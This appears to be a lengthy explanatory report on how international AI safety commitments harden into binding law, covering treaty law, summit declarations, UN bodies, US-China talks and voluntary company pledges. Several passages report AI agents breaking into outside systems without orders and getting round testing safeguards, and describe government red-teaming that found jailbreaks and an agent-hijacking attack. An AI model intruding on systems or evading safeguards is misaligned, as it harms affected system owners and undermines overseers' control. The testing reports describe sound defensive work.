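# How international AI safety commitments become binding: diplomacy, company pledges, law and public mobilisation

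## What makes an international commitment binding or checkable

International AI safety commitments are promises that governments and AI developers make, to one another and to the public, about how they will build, test and release advanced AI systems. Most concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They include treaties between states, summit declarations, pledges on company websites, and one jurisdiction's laws that apply to foreign developers who want to sell there.

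A commitment is binding when it is a duty in force under international, regional or national law and breaching it has legal consequences. It is verifiable when it is precise enough, and gives outsiders enough access, for them to tell whether a party is meeting it. A commitment can have one property without the other. A treaty can bind governments to negotiate in good faith, but nobody can say for certain when a government has stopped doing so. A company can publish an exact testing schedule that any reader could compare with the published results, but the schedule is a voluntary commitment that the company can legally drop at any time.

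### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text. Under Article 9, adoption needs the consent of every participating state, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a text by objecting.

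States then sign the treaty. For most major treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to do what the treaty prescribes, though news reports often treat it as the moment of commitment. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature subject to ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue with the process and qualifies it to ratify later. The one duty that signing carries, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

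Ratification is the international act by which a state formally consents to be bound by a treaty, usually by depositing a document with the treaty's official keeper. It is separate from the parliamentary vote that many countries hold beforehand, though people often confuse the two. The time between signing and ratifying lets governments win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty will require.

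A treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, even if states have ratified it. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, commonly a number of ratifications and sometimes a particular mix of states. From that date, the parties must perform their duties in good faith (Article 26 of the Vienna Convention) and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). Entry into force can take years. The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Two years later, it had one of the five ratifications it needed, according to Portfolio's Hungarian press report *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

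### Declarations, pledges and domestic law

According to the United Nations guide, an instrument's legal force depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. Its title is weak evidence of that intent. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duty, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a legally binding treaty.

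Treaty law does not bind a company to its pledge, because the Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states. A company that lies about its testing may still break a law against deceiving customers or investors. The duty then comes from that law, and the company can avoid liability by promising less.

Domestic and regional law can bind companies more directly than treaties do. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012), an EU regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. National parliaments don't have to ratify it, and it can impose duties directly on companies. The EU's AI Act is a regulation of this kind, with named supervisors and fines that scale with a firm's worldwide turnover, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. A national statute can also bind companies directly, but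 only within one country. A treaty on model testing would bind governments, most of which would then have to pass laws before developers had any duty to test their models.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three dimensions for comparing instruments this different. Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct by the rules and procedures of law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is the authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others, as a selection of the paper's ratings shows.

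| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
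| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are rough, as Abbott and colleagues acknowledge, because "high" and "low" leave out detail. A formally binding treaty may still contain soft duties. The articles of the International Monetary Fund, for example, oblige members only to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. Most arms-control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

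Precision matters more in international rules than in domestic law. American antitrust law can use a phrase as loose as "conspiracies in restraint of trade" because courts have spent decades defining it. Few international rules have courts to do this, so the actors who must obey a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. One example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. But a precise rule is not necessarily demanding. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them more than a limit of 55.

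Delegation ranges from a forum for talks, through mediation and arbitration, to courts whose decisions are binding. Greater precision can reduce delegation, because the more exactly a text defines a duty, the less it leaves for a third party to decide. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later refinement of the scheme, describes this tension. At the 1998 Rome conference, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime partly to limit the new international criminal court's discretion.

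Harder commitments are not always better. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements and can have good reasons for it. Soft arrangements also sometimes harden. The 1985 ozone convention was binding but mostly urged action in general terms; two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, with detailed rules. Defenders of today's AI pledges can cite that sequence, but other regimes have stayed as they were or grown weaker.

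### Why good compliance may mean little

Precise and binding rules can still be hard to check. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set numerical limits on warship tonnage. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, recount that two American aircraft carriers came closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. According to research they cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of. They argue that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

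Their larger argument is about depth, meaning how far an obligation requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. They were replying to the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties with very little enforcement. These scholars argued that most breaches come from ambiguous texts, weak administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and that the remedy is consultation, assistance and openness, while punishment mostly does harm.

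Downs and colleagues accept the finding about compliance but dispute what follows from it. States choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a clean record may mean only that they make promises that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts about as many mistakes at their concerts as at concerts in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less time to rehearse may have chosen easier music.

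Measuring an agreement's depth therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on conditions at the time of signing or on a continuation of the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. By this standard, several famous treaties look shallow. The SALT I interim agreement of the 1970s froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. SALT II allowed the nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

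A simple model shows why deeper promises should need more enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Cheating is punished by a return to high tariffs for one or more periods, or permanently. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an interest rate of 5 percent, but deeper cuts generally need more enforcement in games of this kind.

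The argument's proponents concede that enforcement matters much less if most international problems are matters of coordination, where nobody gains by cheating. The missile and force reductions agreed around the end of the Cold War are also awkward for the argument, because they were large and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the old trend no longer shows what Moscow would have done without the agreements. That is reasonable, but it also shows how much judging a treaty depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

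An AI developer's record of keeping a commitment should be compared with what the developer was already doing. A company that promises to run tests it already runs will comply perfectly without changing its behaviour.

### One promise, hardened in four steps

Suppose a developer announces that it will test its models, without specifying which models, what tests, when, or what happens after a bad result. The developer could keep that commitment by spending one afternoon asking a model trial questions.

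The first step is to make the promise precise. For example, a company could promise to run a named set of tests on every model above a stated size before release, publish the scores within 30 days, and withhold any model that crosses a stated danger threshold. Critics could then compare what the company does with what it promised, at least if it publishes honestly, but the company could still rewrite the pledge.

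Next, a legislature writes the same commitment into law. The company can no longer drop it when a rival pulls ahead, and breaking it is illegal, not just embarrassing. But the regulator still relies on the company's own account of its tests.

The third step gives an independent evaluator access to the model and the test records, with authority to run further tests and report to the regulator. Now somebody can discover that the company tested a weaker version than the one it sold, or stopped a test early. This step supplies the verifiability that a precise text alone could not, and it delegates authority to a third party. (The technical methods are a subject of their own.)

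Finally, the law adds a fine that scales with turnover and a power to halt the release, both open to appeal in court. Without these penalties, a company might accept a bad report in order to ship first. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, the violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gains from the violation. A fine proportional to the harm done deters only if it meets this condition, even if it seems fairer.

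The finished duty scores well on obligation, precision and delegation, but it could still be shallow. It would not affect any release if every developer already ran those tests and the threshold lay far above anything a model could reach. Conversely, a voluntary promise to stop training at a threshold the next model will probably cross is demanding for as long as the company keeps it.

### Diplomacy and mobilisation

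Promises become binding because people push for it. Elite diplomacy is bargaining among heads of government, officials, executives and invited experts, with little public involvement. Mass mobilisation is organised public pressure through marches, walkouts, petitions, strikes, and campaigns aimed at voters and lawmakers.

In practice, public pressure and inside influence overlap. An open letter from a laboratory's employees is a public campaigning method, but the company cannot easily replace the people who sign it, so a few dozen of them may have more influence than a large crowd outside. A campaign may get voters to write to a legislator and also send a specialist to discuss the wording of a bill. At the international level, campaigners often work with friendly governments, which can submit proposals in negotiations where campaigners cannot. Formal talks may also include campaigners. The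 negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty brought civil society and companies together with governments, according to the Global Public Policy Institute's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

It is more useful to classify an action by where its leverage comes from than by who takes it. For example, a private briefing for a minister counts as elite diplomacy even if a protest group gives it, and a walkout counts as mobilisation even if highly paid engineers stage it.

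### When a mechanism deserves credit

When a company delays a model after a summit, a protest and a new law, it is hard to tell which of them caused the delay. Abbott and colleagues warn that even the effect of legal status is hard to isolate, because actors also comply to protect their reputation or in the hope that others will reciprocate. Three kinds of evidence help, but each can mislead.

Timing is the easiest to establish. The pressure has to come before the decision, and the decision should not already have been likely without it. Some cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified, which suggests that the protocol did not cause them. This evidence is not conclusive, because manufacturers may have made the cuts in anticipation of the rules.

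Decision-makers' explanations can help show that public pressure influenced a decision. Minutes and internal messages from the time deserve more weight than a press release, because an executive may prefer to credit the company's principles, a minister may not want to appear to have given in to a crowd, and campaigners have reason to claim a victory.

The strongest evidence of whether pressure changed an actor's behaviour comes from comparable actors who did not face the same pressure. If companies outside a law's reach made the same change at the same time, the law probably did little. This comparison is difficult for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers and they watch one another closely, so a rule or scandal that hits one soon influences the others. A company that changes course without facing a protest may still be responding to a protest against a rival.

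## Summits, United Nations forums and talks between the United States and China

Governments negotiate over AI safety at the United Nations, in direct talks between the United States and China, and at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023. By early December 2026, these negotiations had produced several declarations, a few government bodies that test models, a scientific report, and a promised hotline between the United States and China, though neither country has explained how it would work. They had not created a binding duty for any AI developer.

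### How a summit produces a text

The host government drafts a declaration and sends it to the countries it has invited. Their officials send back changes, many of them deletions or softer verbs, and the host writes a new draft that more countries will accept. By the time ministers or leaders arrive, officials have usually settled most of the wording.

A declaration of this kind creates no legal duty, so the host needs no formal vote, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign. The host has to choose between more signatories and stronger wording, and it usually cares most about a few powerful governments. If it wants both the United States and China to sign, the wording can be only as strong as the more reluctant of the two will accept.

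After the signing, responsibility passes to the next host. The summit series has no permanent secretariat, so nobody has the job of checking whether signatories kept their promises or of putting unresolved issues on the next summit's agenda. Each host picks its own theme. Britain chose safety, France "action" and India "impact".

In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a video meeting on frontier AI that ended in a joint declaration, which governments published under different titles. The Élysée called it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands called it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada called it the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

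### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Signatories | Main promises on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify shared risks, study them together, meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Link the safety institutes; propose risk thresholds before the next summit |
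| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None beyond noting earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None beyond recognising the value of security and of voluntary industry measures |

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, notably including both the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They made only mild promises in response: to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop policies country by country. The only promise that an outsider could easily check was the one to meet again. A smaller group of governments, without China, separately agreed with leading developers that states should have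 a role in testing models before and after release.

The Seoul summit produced the most precise commitment of the series. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Their examples of what might count included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that can evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments at the summit.

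The Paris statement contained no thresholds. It was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the danger of a few firms dominating the market. On safety, its signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

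A year later in New Delhi, both countries signed the declaration, as did China. It covered access to computing power, skills, science and economic growth, but contained no specific demands on the developers of frontier models. It had the most signatories of any declaration in the series and some of the weakest language on frontier safety, as one would expect if hosts weaken the wording to get more countries to sign.

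Four summits are a small sample, though, and the trade-off is not the only explanation. The American presidency changed hands between the Seoul and Paris summits, and a White House hostile to AI regulation would probably have weakened the texts however many countries the host had invited. The hosts' interests changed too. India, like many of the countries that joined in New Delhi, has few frontier developers to restrain, and many of its people would like cheaper access to frontier AI.

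### The institutes and the scientific report

The summits' more durable products were institutions. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of Bletchley, and at Seoul the leaders declared that they intended to link such institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Much of its joint work has been on measurement. Several institutes test the same model and compare results, because one institute's finding is of little use to another if small differences in method would have reversed it.

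The institutes started with very unequal funding. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that initially received £100 million, and the institute later put its budget at about £66 million a year. Congress gave the American institute, housed in the federal standards agency, up to $10 million for its first year. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network later also dropped "safety" from its name.

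Pre-deployment testing works by agreement. A developer gives an institute early access to a model, sometimes with certain safeguards switched off so that staff can see what the model can do without them. The staff test the model in areas such as biology and hacking, and also try to get past its safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, which decides what to do. When the early tests took place, no law gave the British or American institute a right to see a model or to stop its release.

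In their first joint exercise, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The American team reported that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their results about a month after Anthropic released the model, and warned that their time and resources had been limited.

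Tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf, made a better case for the testing in 2025. The American centre found two security flaws that OpenAI had at first thought nobody could exploit. Its testers combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Britain's institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic restructured one of its safeguards after the institutes found ways round it.

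By the standards set out in the previous section, the ChatGPT Agent episode is fairly strong evidence. The report came before the fix, and the company had considered and dismissed the flaws, so without the report it probably would not have fixed them when it did.

Broader claims are harder to support. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Developers also attack their own models and hire others to do it, so the institute cannot take credit for all of this large improvement. It also found such jailbreaks in every system it tested.

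Most of these changes repaired safeguards. No institute stopped a release or made a company train a different model in any of these cases. A developer can withdraw access if it finds the testers too slow or too critical, and the institutes must know this when they choose how bluntly to write. But companies also have reason to want free help from government specialists in finding weaknesses before criminals do, which may explain why voluntary access has worked as well as it has.

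The other lasting product is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. An interim version appeared before Seoul in 2024, a full one before Paris in 2025 and a second edition before New Delhi in 2026. The report reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps keep governments with opposed policies on the panel. Staff at the British institute run its secretariat, which gives it a continuity that the summits lack. The report gives negotiators a common set of facts, but governments are not obliged to act on them.

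### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has set up something similar with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise the research each year without prescribing policy. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others, with sessions in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue's formal output is a summary by its co-chairs, so governments don't have to agree on a text. The Assembly limited both bodies to civilian AI.

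In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No country has a veto there, so a majority can create a body over American objections, but it cannot make American companies open their models to that body. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to an opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

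China's public position is nearly the opposite. It favours governance through the UN and has also proposed its own organisation. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi Jinping used a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in late 2025 to promote a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would set rules and make AI a public good. Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai. The US government is unlikely to subject American developers to rules written there.

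### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a one-page appeal. Press accounts differ on who signed it, particularly on whether France did, and some counted 22 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the signatories on the day of publication as 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister.

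The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France, the United States, China, Britain and India were not among them. The Call stayed open for other leaders to join.

The signatories pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and breaking into real systems. They asked for three things:

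1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

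Some coverage made the Call sound firmer than it is. Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, for instance, describes it as a call for binding international oversight. The leaders used the word "mandatory" only in a request to companies. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted, the Call creates no agency or testing regime and specifies no thresholds. The lack of thresholds is the most telling gap, because ministers had agreed at Seoul to work on them, and more than two years later a new group of leaders was proposing an institution that would need them.

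The two sponsors also had different institutions in mind. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it fell under the UN. Støre looked to the G7 and G20, groups of large economies that he considered more focused.

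António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call. Five days after its launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further in his speech to the General Assembly. He thought it was too late for a halt, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake, but wanted states to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also saw a need for a body that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for networks. Garekar reported that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

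A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on principles and create institutions but leave the demanding duties for later protocols, the pattern used for ozone. States can join before they agree on those duties, but the protocols may never follow. In the ozone case, governments knew which chemicals they wanted to reduce, and manufacturers were finding substitutes. There is no agreement yet on what an AI protocol would limit, and developers have no safer product that could replace their most capable models without losing them business.

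The General Assembly would normally have to open a negotiation before the proposal in Balakrishnan's speech could become a treaty. By early December 2026, the Assembly was not known to have decided to start talks on a convention or on the institution in the Call, so Singapore's proposal remained one government's idea for others to consider.

### The Paris meeting of November 2026

Another declaration did follow. On 9 November Macron held a video meeting of about 50 people, including national leaders, researchers and the heads of AI laboratories. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States did not sign the declaration. The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

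Five of these six had already signed the September Call, so France was the only new government, and most of the new signatories were companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but Google and Meta did not. The companies accepted some independent testing, early warnings about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting models down.

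The text mostly describes future work. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards that keep up with advances in capability. Evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Such a directory would help outsiders, who could look for models that were missing from it. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

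### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States, which hosts most frontier developers, and China, its main rival, have mostly dealt with each other on AI outside larger international groups. Their officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

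Neither government had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine, so by the standard of depth the statement required little of either. It was also a political statement that could not be verified, since an outsider cannot tell how far a general relies on software when advising a president. Still, it drew a clear line while both militaries were adopting AI, and any later government that wanted to cross it would have to abandon its predecessor's public position.

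At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House's account used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry's used "AI". The two accounts were otherwise similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

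A hotline would let Washington tell Beijing quickly that an intrusion by AI agents was an accident. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack.

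The US-China channel for AI incidents needs rules on when to use it and what each side must disclose, but neither government has published any. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. InfoCom (2026), in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, reported that the channel also had no starting date.

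Specialists who spoke to VOA described what such rules might contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. But he noted that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents, so that it had warnings to pass on. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted both leaders to be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

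A duty to report would also have a drawback for each side. To explain that an intrusion was an accident, a government may have to reveal how its model behaved and what the developer knew, which a rival would like to learn. Triolo thought that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected such secrets. A channel with no duties avoids this problem but lets each side stay silent whenever that looks safer.

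### Did the November round take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the annual Asia-Pacific summit, and AI was on the agenda. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Accounts of the summit describe what the leaders discussed but mention no separate session of experts, exchange of test methods or opening of the channel. The leaders therefore seem to have discussed AI as scheduled, but the technical round of the dialogue, promised in September, remains unconfirmed.

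The two governments' accounts of what the leaders agreed also differ in emphasis. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent went further on American television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

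If Bessent's version is accurate, it extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to major operations of every kind, but in looser terms. Nobody defined "major", and a human could count as "involved" in a decision by approving a list of targets without having time to read it. A minister's interview is also a weak basis for a commitment between two militaries.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", although in September he had said he was reluctant to add any. He did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

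### Is the talking worth it?

Defenders of summits can point to results that would probably not exist without them. The scientific report came out of the Bletchley summit. The British and American institutes might have started anyway, since both governments were already worried about frontier models, but the summits gave them a deadline and later a network. One of those institutes had access to a product with a flaw that let strangers take over a user's computer, and that access helped get the flaw fixed.

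Contact between rivals has some value in itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought that the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. If he is right, a treaty was never possible, and it makes little sense to fault the talks for not producing one.

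The critics' best evidence is that the requests change little. Governments and companies endorsed testing before release at Bletchley in 2023. Leaders asked for it again in September 2026, and a group that included many of them did so seven weeks later in Paris. The testing was voluntary each time. The later texts add independent evaluators, incident reports and a public directory, which could be read as slow progress. But a government that failed to act on Bletchley faced no consequences and could sign the next declaration on the same terms as everyone else.

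UN talks on cyber security suggest how long diplomacy can continue without producing binding rules. Government experts first met in 2004, and in 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The next round of talks collapsed. In 2018 the General Assembly split the work into two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms. A permanent forum has since taken over, but the norms are still not binding. The article in The Indian Express draws the fairly hopeful lesson that norms without enforcement build habits of consultation and a common language, but it also concedes that AI moves too fast for a process that takes a decade.

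AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks the whole effort is aimed at the wrong target. When the September Call came out, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on, but that European digital law and existing laws against computer intrusion could restrain them now if governments enforced them. The reckless behaviour would soon end, he said, if executives faced prison or their firms faced fines in the billions. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported his remarks.

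Spielkamp is surely right that an existing law can be enforced sooner than an unwritten treaty. But European and American laws apply to a Chinese developer only where it does business or causes harm within their jurisdiction, and European and American courts cannot assure the Chinese government that an intrusion the night before was an accident. That requires a working line of communication between the American and Chinese governments, and as of late November neither government had said that one existed.

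## Safety pledges by AI companies and how far they were kept

AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, usually because a government asked for them. The four most important sets, all voluntary, are the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they signed at Seoul in 2024, a code of conduct from the G7, and the White House accord of September 2026. Researchers who studied the earlier sets found that companies mostly did what took little effort or what customers would notice, and that outsiders often could not tell whether the companies had done the rest.

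### The wording of the four pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they committed to research AI's harms to society and use AI on problems such as climate change.

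Some of the pledges are much more specific than others. Signatories would "establish or join" a forum for sharing information, which a company can do just by becoming a member. They would also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is so vague that it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking it. The scope was also narrow at first, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model as strong as GPT-4, then one of the leading models, without the pledges applying to it.

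The Seoul commitments are more demanding. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to "assess the risks" of a frontier model before deploying it, to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

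Other clauses considerably weaken these commitments. A company's approach "may evolve in the future" as long as it publishes its reasons. The company can also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself judges whether that is the case.

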